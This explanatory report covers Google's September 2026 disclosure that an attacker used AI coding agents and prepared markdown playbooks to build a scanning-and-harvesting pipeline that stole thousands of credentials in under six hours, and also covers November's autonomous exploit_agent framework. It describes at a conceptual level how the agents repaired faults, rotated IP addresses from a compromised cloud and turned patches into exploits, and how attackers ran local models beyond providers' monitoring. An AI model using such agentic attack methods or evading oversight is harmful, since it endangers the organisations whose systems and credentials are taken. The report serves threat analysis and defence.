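# The theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours by AI agents, reported by Google in September 2026

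## What did Google report in September 2026?

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used AI agents (language models that can operate tools and act on the results) to steal thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a recurring report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) on how attackers use AI, disclosed the theft on 8 September 2026. The attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the theft from there. The credentials belonged to people or organisations other than the one the attacker had broken into. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for other organisations, traced the campaign to a suspected financially motivated actor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used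 AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

The attacker broke into the cloud system before the six hours began. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by saying that AI agents compromised the system themselves, but later agrees with SiliconANGLE that the attacker got in and then deployed the agents there. The system was the attacker's foothold, the first system an intruder controls and works from. The six hours cover planning, building and running the theft, and neither outlet says when the break-in happened.

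### GTIG and Mandiant

GTIG and Mandiant are both part of Google. GTIG tracks hacking groups over months and years, gives them labels such as UNC6780, and publishes its findings. Mandiant does incident response. When an organisation finds an intruder in its systems, Mandiant's staff examine the logs and any files the intruder left, work out how the intruder got in and what was taken, and help to close the way in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a review of attacks in 2025, is based on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations that year.

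The tracker draws on these investigations. The news site CyberInsider lists the September edition's sources as Mandiant's casework, GTIG's tracking of attackers, and activity that Google detected on its own platforms. The platform data show what people ask Gemini, Google's own AI model, but not what they ask competitors' models. Investigating a victim's machines can reveal AI use regardless of which company made the model. In one earlier case, Mandiant found that a credential-stealing program, QUIETVAULT, used an AI command-line tool on the infected machine.

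Everything public about the six-hour theft comes from Google, either from its report or from statements its staff gave to journalists. Google has not named the victim, so outsiders cannot easily check the account. Google also sells security services, which gives it some reason to make a case like this sound alarming. But GTIG also cautioned that it has not seen attackers run fully autonomous operations against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider.

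### Why steal credentials?

A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password. Much of the traffic between computers depends on credentials that no person types. An API key is a long string of characters that one program sends to another with each request to identify the account to charge and determine what to allow. An access token works similarly. A service typically issues one after a successful login, then accepts it in place of the login for hours, months or sometimes indefinitely.

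Keys and tokens can be more useful to a thief than passwords. Many services ask a person logging in for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. A program can't supply that code, so a copied key often works from anywhere until its owner cancels it. The thief's requests look much like the owner's. Depending on the account, the key may give access to stored files, customer databases, or the power to rent more computers. SiliconANGLE reports a case from April 2026 in which an attacker found an exposed access token for GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code, and used it to rent high-performance graphics processors at the victim's expense.

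Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise underlay 83% of the compromises it covered for the second half of 2025. It also noted that attackers were harvesting tokens for third-party online services to copy data quietly and on a large scale. One company's token can open another company's data, which is partly why the number of third-party credentials stolen understates their value.

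Google did not say what happened to the credentials after the theft, as EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) pointed out. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a group, which it does not connect to this theft, that either sells what it steals or passes it to partners who extort the victims.

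Credential harvesting means collecting credentials in bulk, usually with software that scans many systems for known weaknesses and copies any secrets it can reach. Criminals did this long before they had language models. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers said the case was important because of the operation's speed and independence, and that the hacking techniques were not new.

### Chatbots, scripts and agents

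For years, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026), attackers asked AI for malware or a phishing message and then used the output themselves. A criminal who asked a chatbot for a scanning program, for example, would have to copy the code into a file, run it, and paste any errors back into the chat to get a correction.

A user gives an AI agent a goal and access to tools, and the language model chooses each next step based on the result of the last. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly defined agentic AI as systems that reason through complex tasks and carry out several steps without constant human oversight. Because this definition excludes only constant oversight, a person may still choose the goal, approve certain steps or step in when something goes wrong, which engineers call having a human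 in the loop.

Agents also differ from scripts, which are fixed lists of commands that a computer carries out in order. A script can scan thousands of machines unattended, but it can only handle situations its writer foresaw. If a server replies in an unexpected format or starts to refuse connections, the script stops or repeats the same failure until somebody rewrites it. An agent can use the failure to change the code and try again. In a passage that appears in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, GTIG said that attackers have long relied on scripts and that groups are now upgrading them into systems capable of "making dynamic decisions without the need for human oversight".

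In the September case, the agents' adaptive work included repairing faults and rotating IP addresses, which means changing the network address that traffic comes from so that no single one attracts attention. A script can also rotate addresses, so rotation alone is weak evidence of how capable the agents were. The repairs are better evidence because the agents had to respond to problems that nobody had listed in advance.

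Programmers use AI coding chatbots to write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. The simplest chatbots only write code, but many can now also run it, which makes them agents. According to a guide for engineers from the software company Software Mansion, a coding agent can inspect a whole collection of code, use tools and complete tasks with many steps. A programmer might use one to find and fix a bug overnight. The same abilities let an attacker request a scanner and leave the agent to install it, start it, read its output and repair whatever breaks.

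Attackers use ordinary commercial AI products. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs that Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, had collected from attackers' own machines, which were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The chatbot used in the six-hour theft may have been a similar tool, but SiliconANGLE, ITPro and CyberInsider do not name it.

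*Mastering AI Coding Agents* (2026), a guide from Symbiotic Security, which sells such an agent, warns that an agent free to act on its own can easily drift from its goal without explicit instructions and clear criteria for success. Programmers therefore write agent instructions, text files that tell the agent how to do its work, often in markdown, a plain format with simple marks for headings and lists. The attacker in the September case had such files ready beforehand, which Google called playbooks. GTIG also described the whole setup as a multi-agent framework, software that lets several agents divide and coordinate a task.

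### The dates

CyberInsider calls the September publication the "Q3 2026 AI Threat Tracker". The label refers to the quarter of publication, although the intrusion took place in the second quarter. Larsen, a member of GTIG, labels the May edition Q2 in the post *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), and Google filed its summary of the November edition, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), under Q4.

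The theft therefore happened between the start of April and the end of June, and the public learned of it between ten weeks and a little over five months later. Some coverage came later still, including an EconoTimes article published on 16 October, which a reader who sees it first could easily mistake for a report of a second incident.

### The tracker series

The series began in January 2025, when GTIG published a study of how hackers were misusing Gemini. Google later summarized the study as finding that hackers had become more productive but had not gained novel capabilities. They were writing and researching faster.

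Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025, announced a new phase in which attackers were deploying malware that used AI while it ran and could change its behaviour partway through. In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Joyce, writing as vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, made the slightly more modest claim that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware.

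In February 2026, the main finding concerned attacks on AI models themselves. GTIG and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, saw more attempts to copy a model by sending it large numbers of prompts and training another model on the answers. One campaign against Gemini used more than 100,000 prompts. The February edition also reported that attackers were interested in AI agents, but Google had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild".

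Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the edition of 11 May, is best known for reporting a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker knows of it or has a fix. Criminals had planned to exploit this one on a mass scale, and GTIG believed they had used AI to help find it and build the attack code. SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case, but Google claimed "high confidence", based on signs in the code such as textbook formatting and an invented severity score. GTIG also described a suspected China-linked group that had used agentic tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, and wrote that the language model was "no longer merely a passive advisor".

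An earlier edition had already shown agents at work against real targets. Google said the agents in the May case mapped systems and checked them for weaknesses, but it reported no theft. In September it reported that criminals had completed "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", as quoted by eSecurity Planet. Google says it saw attackers move from asking a model for help to handing it tasks with many steps, and the credential theft is its clearest example of that change leading to actual loss.

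Some of the change between editions may reflect Google getting better at spotting misuse, rather than attackers doing something new. In February GTIG wrote that its understanding had improved during late 2025, as it began to see links between misuse of Gemini and real attacks. But Anthropic also described the change in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out two days after the September tracker and covered misuse of Anthropic's own models between December 2025 and August 2026. The chapter on hacking is headed "From assistant to orchestrator". The two companies drew on different evidence, so the trend is less likely to be a product of how Google looks for misuse.

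### The report's other findings

Much of the September edition covers other attacks. Those most easily confused with the six-hour theft are by TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google also labels UNC6780. Since March 2026 it has run supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that other programmers build into their own products. It planted malicious code on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, three large public collections of such software, and followed up with programs that steal credentials. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) attributes the six-hour theft to TeamPCP, but no other account does. SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News treat the theft and TeamPCP's attacks separately, and EconoTimes states that Google did not identify the attacker. SecurityWeek may have confused them because both involve stealing credentials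 for money, but without a statement from Google there is no good reason to link them.

GTIG also reported thefts of AI models and computing power. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in which attackers took proprietary models, source code and prompts, and that one healthcare company lost drug research along with a model. UNC6508, a group with suspected links to China, appears to have run freely available AI models inside other organisations' cloud systems, where the companies that sell AI models could not monitor its prompts. According to CyberInsider, GTIG also discovered a server named "Recon", separate from Mandiant's case, that held more than 23,800 harvested secrets.

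## How did the system steal thousands of credentials in under six hours?

The attacker supplied a foothold, a short prompt and some prepared files. The AI agents used these to build software that searched other organisations' systems for weaknesses and copied the credentials it found. Press accounts of Google's report mostly agree on the order of events but give few technical details.

### The foothold

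The attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure (the computers, storage and network connections it rents from a provider). How they got in is not public.

The break-in gave the attacker machines to run the agents on and internet addresses registered to somebody else. Without that access, a criminal has to rent servers, usually under a false name, and start again whenever the hosting company closes the account. An intruder with enough permissions in a cloud account can start more machines within minutes. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another intrusion from the same Google report, in which the attacker switched on the victim's AI services, started new machines and asked for a larger allowance of graphics processors. It is unclear from the accounts of the six-hour theft whether its attacker started new machines or used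 existing ones.

### The prompt and the playbooks

The attacker then gave the AI coding chatbot the agent instructions and a prompt that ITPro calls "simple". *Hackers are creating AI frameworks for mass credential theft*, dev.ua's summary of an article from the news site BleepingComputer, reports that there was only one prompt. A simple prompt was probably enough because the markdown playbooks contained the detail. SiliconANGLE reports that the playbooks drove both the scanning and the harvesting.

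Nobody has published these playbooks, but the "Recon" server that GTIG found separately gives some idea of how attackers organise such files. According to CyberInsider, it held files named AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md and agentic_vuln_research.md, and a folder called "memory". The names suggest that its operator stored general instructions for the agents, background knowledge and notes on earlier work separately. The attacker in Mandiant's case may have organised the playbooks differently.

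Written playbooks save time because the attacker makes each decision once, in advance, and every agent can read it. A model given only a goal has to work out which targets are worth attacking, what order to do things in and when to give up on a target. It may choose badly, or stop and ask. The attacker can also reuse the playbooks in the next campaign.

Someone still had to write them before the operation, which might have taken an afternoon or weeks of trial and error.

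### Building the pipeline

The chatbot used the prompt and the playbooks to plan the campaign and build what CyberInsider describes as an automated pipeline for scanning and harvesting. A pipeline is a chain of programs in which each passes its output to the next. This one presumably tested systems for weaknesses, copied credentials from the weak ones, and stored the results.

A coding agent can draft one part of a system in a minute or two and run it immediately, and several agents can work on different parts at the same time. A programmer working alone would write and test one part at a time, stopping to look up how unfamiliar services behave, which could easily take days. ITPro reports that the framework let the attacker work at a speed and scale usually associated with larger groups with more resources.

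The accounts don't describe how the attacker's agents divided the work. Google Cloud has described one of Google's own multi-agent systems, which looks for software flaws so that engineers can fix them. Some of its agents draft test programs, and others compile and run them. When a test program fails to build, a repair agent uses the error messages to fix the faulty settings or missing components. Other agents watch the running tests and adjust the inputs to reach deeper into the code. The attacker's framework may have divided the work similarly, although a single agent could also have done most of these jobs in turn.

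### Scanning and harvesting

A vulnerability scanner sends requests to each machine on a list of targets and checks the replies for known signs of weakness, such as an outdated program or a file of secrets that anyone can open. It then produces a shorter list of systems that an attacker can probably get into.

Ordinary scanners are already fast, so the agents probably did little to speed up scanning, but they could save time between tasks. In a campaign that people run by hand, a scan may finish overnight and the results wait until somebody wakes up, discards the false alarms and decides what to attack. An agent can start on the first result while the scan is still running. In *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Morris contrasts models used for isolated tasks with agents that scan targets, respond to errors and carry on with limited human input.

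The agents went on to collect thousands of third-party credentials. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, called the operation a "mass exploitation campaign" in a statement to The Hacker News. Exploitation means using a flaw to get into a system or make it do something its owner did not intend. Together with the scanning, his description suggests that the agents took most of the credentials from other organisations' systems. The credentials could in principle have come from the first victim's own files instead, since a company's cloud systems often hold keys to its suppliers' and customers' systems.

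At the end of Mitchell's article, GTIG describes a move from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". An infostealer copies saved passwords from a computer after its owner installs it by mistake, so the thief gets only what the infected machines hold. A harvesting agent instead searches for systems that hold secrets. Mitchell does not say which operation GTIG meant. It may have been Recon, but the description also fits the six-hour theft.

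According to CyberInsider, Recon could also test whether the secrets it stored still worked. No report mentions such a test during the theft, so the thousands of credentials may include duplicates and keys that their owners had already cancelled.

### Repairing errors

EconoTimes reports that the chatbot adapted when tasks hit problems, and CyberInsider says the agents resolved errors in real time. Large scans often run into problems because servers stop answering, disks fill up, or a machine lacks a software library that a program needs. Code that a chatbot has just written may also contain bugs.

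An agent usually fixes errors in its code in a loop. It runs a program, and if the program fails, the model reads the error message alongside the code, identifies a possible cause, changes the code and runs it again. If the second attempt also fails, the new error message gives the model more information about the cause. A programmer can prepare a fixed script for many failures, for example by having it retry a lost connection or skip a server that doesn't answer, but the script still stops at a failure that nobody foresaw.

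An example with invented numbers shows how much repair speed matters. Suppose a new pipeline has 20 parts, each with a 90% chance of working the first time. The chance that all 20 work is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the pipeline will very likely need repairs. Now suppose that 20 faults occur during the six hours, and each stops the work until it is fixed. An operator who needs ten minutes to notice, understand and fix each fault loses three hours and 20 minutes, more than half the available time. An agent that needs one minute per fault loses 20 minutes. Writing the code quickly would not have helped the attacker much if repairs had then taken half the available time.

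Attack code often fails when it isn't repaired, as a later episode shows. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that software makers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, on 21 October. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) appeared. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written them. A model can easily produce attack code, but an agent that runs the code and sees it fail has a chance of making it work.

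Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* makes a similar distinction between automated and autonomous systems in defence. The company, which sells security products, argues that scripts and playbooks speed up the response in a specific context but don't necessarily work across the different phases of an attack. The playbooks it describes are fixed procedures, whereas the attacker's were instructions to a model that could work out steps they didn't specify.

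It is hard to judge how impressive the repairs were because the accounts don't give the number or type of errors the agents met. "Troubleshooting" could range from repeating a failed request to rewriting much of the scanner. If most of the errors were lost connections, a well-written script would have handled them nearly as well.

### Changing addresses

Many websites and firewalls limit how many requests they accept from each IP address. A human operator would have to notice that requests were being refused, find another address and restart the scan. ITPro reports that the agents got around these limits without manual intervention, and refers to "IP rotation logic". The phrase suggests ordinary code that switches address under set conditions, so the agents may only have had to start it and keep it running.

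The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, which makes it harder to block. Defenders rely partly on lists of addresses with a history of abuse, and a legitimate business's addresses are unlikely to be on them. Large cloud providers also host many businesses, so a company that blocks all traffic from one provider may cut off its own customers. It can safely block a single address, but the agents may have moved to the next one by then.

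CyberInsider says the legitimate addresses "potentially" made the traffic harder to distinguish from normal activity. The addresses hide who is sending the requests, but a target can still recognise a scan from the requests themselves. Otto reports GTIG's view that the automated attack tools it described in November sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. The attacker in the six-hour theft may have done the same, since traces matter less if the theft is over before anybody reads the logs.

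dev.ua gives a different version, in which the agents sent traffic through "other compromised cloud environments". That would mean the attacker controlled several organisations' systems. ITPro, SiliconANGLE and EconoTimes all describe a single compromised cloud, and dev.ua was summarising another outlet's article, so a single cloud is more likely.

### What does "under six hours" cover?

Some coverage includes the first break-in in the six hours or attributes it to the agents. ITPro's opening sentence does both. The subheading of IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) describes the attackers as "letting AI agents run the break-in". Mitchell writes of a cloud compromise that "led to" the campaign in less than six hours, which a reader could take to mean that the six hours began with the compromise.

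The six hours most likely began when the attacker set the chatbot to planning, not at the break-in. The body of ITPro's article, which stays close to Google's own wording, reports that the attacker used the chatbot, the prompt and the instructions to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign in less than six hours. Mitchell attributes nearly the same three verbs to Google, and none of them refers to breaking in. SiliconANGLE and EconoTimes both report that the break-in came before the use of the chatbot. The attacker may still have used AI in the break-in, but Google is not quoted as saying so. IBTimes UK may have been using "break-in" loosely to mean the whole theft.

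The accounts also differ slightly about how much of the operation was finished within six hours. CyberInsider says that the attacker used the framework to "build and launch" the operation in that time, and dev.ua has "planned and launched", so much of the harvesting could have come later. The view that the harvesting was also done within six hours is better supported, because "execute" suggests that the campaign was complete, and EconoTimes attributes to GTIG the statement that the attacker harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours.

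So the six-hour figure probably leaves out both the break-in and the writing of the playbooks, and a company can't use it to estimate how long it has between an intrusion and a theft. The attacker may have been inside the cloud for weeks before starting the chatbot, which would have given the victim longer to notice. But an attacker who already has a working pipeline can skip the planning and building, and might need much less than six hours.

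### How fast was the harvesting?

Google gave no exact count of the credentials, so the pace can only be illustrated. Over six hours, stealing 1,000 credentials would average one every 21.6 seconds, and stealing 9,000 would average one every 2.4 seconds. The agents must have stolen them faster than this, because the six hours also included planning and building. If that work took two hours, the averages would be one every 14.4 seconds and one every 1.6 seconds.

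The theft can be compared with a different campaign that has published counts. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports a theft that lasted ten days. At 50,000 logins, that averages about one every 17 seconds, or 1,250 every six hours. If "thousands" means between 1,000 and 9,000, the six-hour theft was between slightly slower and about seven times faster.

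These averages also don't show that attackers can steal many credentials at once. The ten-day campaign yielded between two and three logins per server. At the same ratio, the six-hour theft would have involved between about 400 and 3,400 systems, but a single badly protected server can hold hundreds of keys, so the real number could be far lower.

The speed of the theft is weak evidence that AI made a difference, because a simple script can also copy a credential every few seconds for hours, which no person could do by hand. The speed of the setup is more striking, since the attacker had a working pipeline within six hours of starting to plan it.

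### What was new?

GTIG thought the agents' speed and independence were what made the theft new. The individual steps support that view, because criminals were already scanning for known flaws, copying secrets, changing addresses and sending traffic through other people's computers before language models existed.

Attackers' use of agents was not entirely new either. According to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, the May edition of Google's tracker had already described a shift from experimental AI use towards more mature workflows. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reported that the September findings showed "forward leaning adversaries were beginning to transition" to agentic workflows. Google thus treats the theft as an early case of a wider trend.

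Getting the parts to work together may still have been difficult. According to SiliconANGLE, a group with suspected links to China used Gemini to design a framework that would scan and analyse targets by itself, but only got as far as trying to build it. But Google disabled the assets used in that effort, so the group may have lost its tools before it could solve the technical problems.

There is also no public sign that the agents in the six-hour theft found any software flaws themselves. The system that Google reported in November came closer to doing so. Otto describes how the system compared the code of widely used software before and after a security fix, inferred the flaw, then wrote and ran an exploit.

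Known techniques can still be harder to stop at this speed. A company whose staff review security alerts each morning might stop a familiar attack that unfolds over a week, but would find a six-hour theft already finished. The accounts of Google's report don't include how long a skilled crew with ordinary scripts would have taken, so nobody outside Google can tell how much time the agents saved. Hultquist is nonetheless most worried about speed, according to SiliconANGLE, and expects criminals to move towards "attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

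## How much of the operation ran without a human?

AI agents carried out much of the theft on their own, but only after the attacker had broken into a cloud system and given them instructions. Some of the coverage makes the attacker's part easy to miss. The Hacker News put "Autonomous AI Agents" in its headline, and SiliconANGLE and ITPro both called the attacker's framework autonomous. "Autonomous" could mean that a machine did one job unattended, or that no person was involved at any point between the break-in and the theft.

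### What the attacker supplied

The attacker supplied the foothold, the chatbot, the prompt and the playbooks, and presumably also the goal, which could have been in the prompt or the playbooks.

It is less clear who chose the targets. The playbooks may have listed the systems to scan, or they may have described a type of system and left the agents to find examples. In the second case, the agents would have made a much larger share of the decisions.

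The attacker may not have written the playbooks personally. A chatbot can draft such files, and criminals often share tools.

### What the agents did alone

ITPro reports that the agents managed the vulnerability scans, troubleshot in real time and rotated IP addresses "without manual intervention". It does not list planning, building or credential harvesting among those tasks. The harvesting probably also ran without a human, since the playbooks drove it too. During the planning and building, the attacker may have exchanged several messages with the chatbot, as programmers usually do, although dev.ua reports a single prompt, which makes a long exchange less likely.

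ITPro also writes that the instructions "enabled" the AI to do these things, which could describe what the agents were told to do rather than what investigators saw them do. SiliconANGLE reports more firmly that troubleshooting and IP rotation "ran without an operator".

The reports do not quote Google on whether a person watched the agents. Many coding agents can either ask the user to approve each command or run without asking. An attacker who chose approval might have approved commands throughout the theft without ever fixing anything by hand. CyberInsider writes that the agents did not need "continuous human input", and Morris writes that they worked without "constant" input. Both descriptions could still be true if a person checked on the agents occasionally. eSecurity Planet describes agents as coordinating parts of attacks "under human direction", but it is describing the general trend,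 not this theft.

The human share of the work also depends on when you start counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker spent ten minutes on the prompt and the agents worked alone for the remaining five hours and 50 minutes. Measured by time, the attacker did about 3% of the work. If the attacker had also spent two eight-hour days breaking in and preparing the playbooks, the share would rise to about 73%. It would be lower if the attacker used the same playbooks for another ten thefts.

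### A scale of autonomy

One way to make "autonomous" more precise is to rank attacks by how many of the decisions a person leaves to the machine while the attack is running.

| Step | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model that advises | The model answers questions or writes code. A person decides what to do with the output and does it. | A criminal asks a chatbot for a phishing message, then sends it. |
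| A fixed script | A program carries out a list of commands unattended. Its writer made every decision in advance. | A scanner checks a list of machines overnight. |
| An agent that runs one stage | The model chooses its own steps within one task, then returns the result to a person. | An agent maps a network and reports what it found. |
| An agent that runs several stages | A person provides the start, such as a foothold and instructions. The agent then moves from one stage to the next by itself. | The six-hour theft |
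| No human in the loop | The system finds its own way into targets and attacks them. Nobody directs or approves any step while it runs. | The system that Google reported in November 2026, at least for finding and exploiting flaws |

Even with no human in the loop, somebody has built the system, switched it on and given it a purpose.

The six-hour theft is best described as an operation that a human started and in which agents ran several stages. The agents scanned for weaknesses and harvested credentials, and no account describes the attacker passing results from one stage to the other. The agents also fixed faults as they arose, so they did more than follow a fixed script. But the attacker provided the foothold and the playbooks, and nobody has reported that the agents worked out on their own how to get into the systems they stole from.

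The operation could arguably be rated less autonomous. If the repairs were trivial, it was closer to a fixed script written by a model.

The theft could arguably be placed higher. The attacker broke into one organisation to get a base, and the agents seem to have attacked many others from there. For those other victims, the whole attack may have run without a person. An attacker who rents a server also sets up a base by hand, and few people would count that as having a human in the loop. Setting up the base is therefore a fairly weak reason on its own for keeping the theft off the top step. The better reason is the lack of evidence. GTIG did not report that the September case had no human in the loop, but it did report this about a different system two months later.

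### Google's caveat in September

Google gave the September edition the title *From Prompting to Autonomy*, but the edition also contained a caution about how far attackers had got. Four outlets report it, in different words:

- CyberInsider writes that GTIG had not seen attackers run end-to-end autonomous pipelines for discovering and exploiting zero-days against real targets.
- Morris writes that GTIG had yet to see fully autonomous exploitation of zero-days against live targets.
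- SiliconANGLE writes that GTIG had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, and doesn't mention zero-days.
- eSecurity Planet writes that Google had not seen a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack, and doesn't mention zero-days either.

Finding a zero-day usually takes skilled research, but an attack can be fully autonomous without using one, because many organisations leave known flaws unpatched for months. Under the narrow version of the caveat, GTIG may already have seen a fully autonomous attack on known flaws, while the broad version rules that out.

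All four outlets paraphrase the caveat. The narrow version, which includes "zero-day", is probably closer to what Google wrote, since a journalist shortening a sentence is more likely to drop the term than to add it. Two outlets include it, although Morris may have relied on earlier coverage. Google may also have made both statements. CyberInsider introduces the narrow one by writing that the researchers cautioned that the activity "does not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking".

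The six-hour theft is consistent with either version of the caveat. No account mentions a zero-day in it, so the narrow caveat doesn't apply. The broad caveat concerns attacks that run autonomously from end to end, and in this one the attacker had provided the foothold and the instructions. Google could therefore call the framework autonomous and still say it had not seen a fully autonomous attack. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the research described the change as incremental rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

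### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026 Google reported a more abrupt change. During the previous quarter, GTIG had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google titled the new edition of the tracker *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* and published a short post with it, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

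The evidence came from a staging server, where attackers keep their tools and stolen data. Its operator had left it exposed to the internet. The server held a multi-agent framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models. Some were frontier models, the most capable available, and others ran locally.

The framework used software makers' fixes to find flaws it could attack. When a maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the changed lines often point to the flaw. Everyone who hasn't yet installed the fix remains exposed. Skilled attackers have long made these comparisons by hand. According to Otto, exploit_agent made them continuously, then drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

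The flaws were not zero-days, because the software's makers had already found and fixed them. exploit_agent therefore overturned Google's September caveat only if the caveat covered all fully autonomous attacks, not just those using zero-days. In that case, the caveat held for about ten weeks. The system discovered the flaws behind published fixes, though the phrase "vulnerability discovery" in the quoted November claim could suggest that it found flaws nobody knew about.

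#### Who ran it and against whom?

Google did not name a group or a government, but comments in the code led it to believe that the operators spoke Russian. Markovic reports that one comment, in a configuration file, labelled a set of API keys "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The word "pilot" suggests that the operator was still trying the system out. Otto adds that the file told its user to enter the keys there and not in a chat. An AI coding assistant may have written that comment, since the advice makes most sense for somebody already talking to a chatbot. The language would still suggest that the operator used Russian, but people speak Russian in many countries, and anyone can plant a Russian comment.

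Data from victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. A person presumably chose that focus, although the operator may have had a list of sites that used the right software.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The server held data stolen from victims, so somebody had used it for successful attacks. It also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server from a browser. One script removed rival attackers' webshells. A person could have run any of these scripts by hand, so the stolen data doesn't prove that exploit_agent got into the victims' systems. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

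Some press accounts go further than the Google sentence they quote, which covers finding and exploiting flaws to get into a network but not exploring the network or taking data afterwards. Otto writes that analysts believe AI ran the whole attack, without a human "at any stage of the intrusion". The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* makes a similarly broad claim in its title. Matthews is more careful and writes that the system could attempt exploitation "without a hacker directing each step".

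Even on the narrow reading, this change is significant because an attacker with exploit_agent doesn't have to know which flaw to use, write the exploit or be working when the fix is released.

#### How does it differ from the six-hour theft?

The two systems automated different parts of an attack. In the six-hour theft, the attacker started with a foothold and playbooks, and the agents reportedly built and ran a large harvesting operation without stopping. exploit_agent reportedly turned a newly published fix into an attack, the step that usually needs the most expertise.

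Google has given a duration and a rough scale for the September case, but neither a duration nor a number of victims for exploit_agent. It has stated that exploit_agent had no human in the loop, so the public knows more about autonomy in that case than in the September one.

Otto writes that until November, Google's trackers had mainly described attackers using AI to speed up work that people still directed. The agents in the six-hour theft were already making decisions during the operation, so the theft doesn't fit that description well. The November report is better understood as a further step in the same direction.

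#### Other agents in the November tracker

GTIG also saw attackers use open-source frameworks for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Markovic names ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. These tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics depending on how the target responds. Attackers used CAIRN against a US aerospace organisation, and a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia.

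In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used the ARTEX framework since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The attacker in the six-hour theft built a framework, but attackers who download one such as ARTEX don't need to.

Most of these tools are probably agents that run one or several stages of an operation after a human starts them. Google expects people to become less involved as the tools and the models inside them improve. But Hultquist told reporters that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

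GTIG's September analysis found that disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Each new fix gives a system like exploit_agent something else to compare, so the system becomes more useful as makers repair more flaws, unless customers also install the repairs faster.

### How much skill does an attacker still need?

The attacker in the six-hour theft used a simple prompt but detailed playbooks, which leaves open whether a less capable criminal could have done the same. On 21 October, the security company CrowdStrike published a study of four groups that had used AI agents in attacks (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). Two of the groups had built sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects a language model to tools and other outside resources, and the other two had simple ones.

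The groups with simple harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to running such attacks on a larger scale was the budget for tokens (the small units of text AI companies usually charge for), rather than engineering complexity. It warned that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months.

Four groups are a small sample, and CrowdStrike chose them because it had noticed their attacks. Criminals who tried a simple harness and failed would be much less likely to appear in the study. Still, the finding shows that elaborate preparation isn't always necessary, so the playbooks may have made the six-hour theft faster or more reliable without being essential to it.

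If the main limit is money for tokens, criminals can avoid it by stealing computing power. Matthews reports that criminals have been stealing access to paid AI services, and that some have run AI systems on companies' cloud accounts. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. It is not public who paid for the chatbot used in the six-hour theft.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has evidence from a much larger group. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

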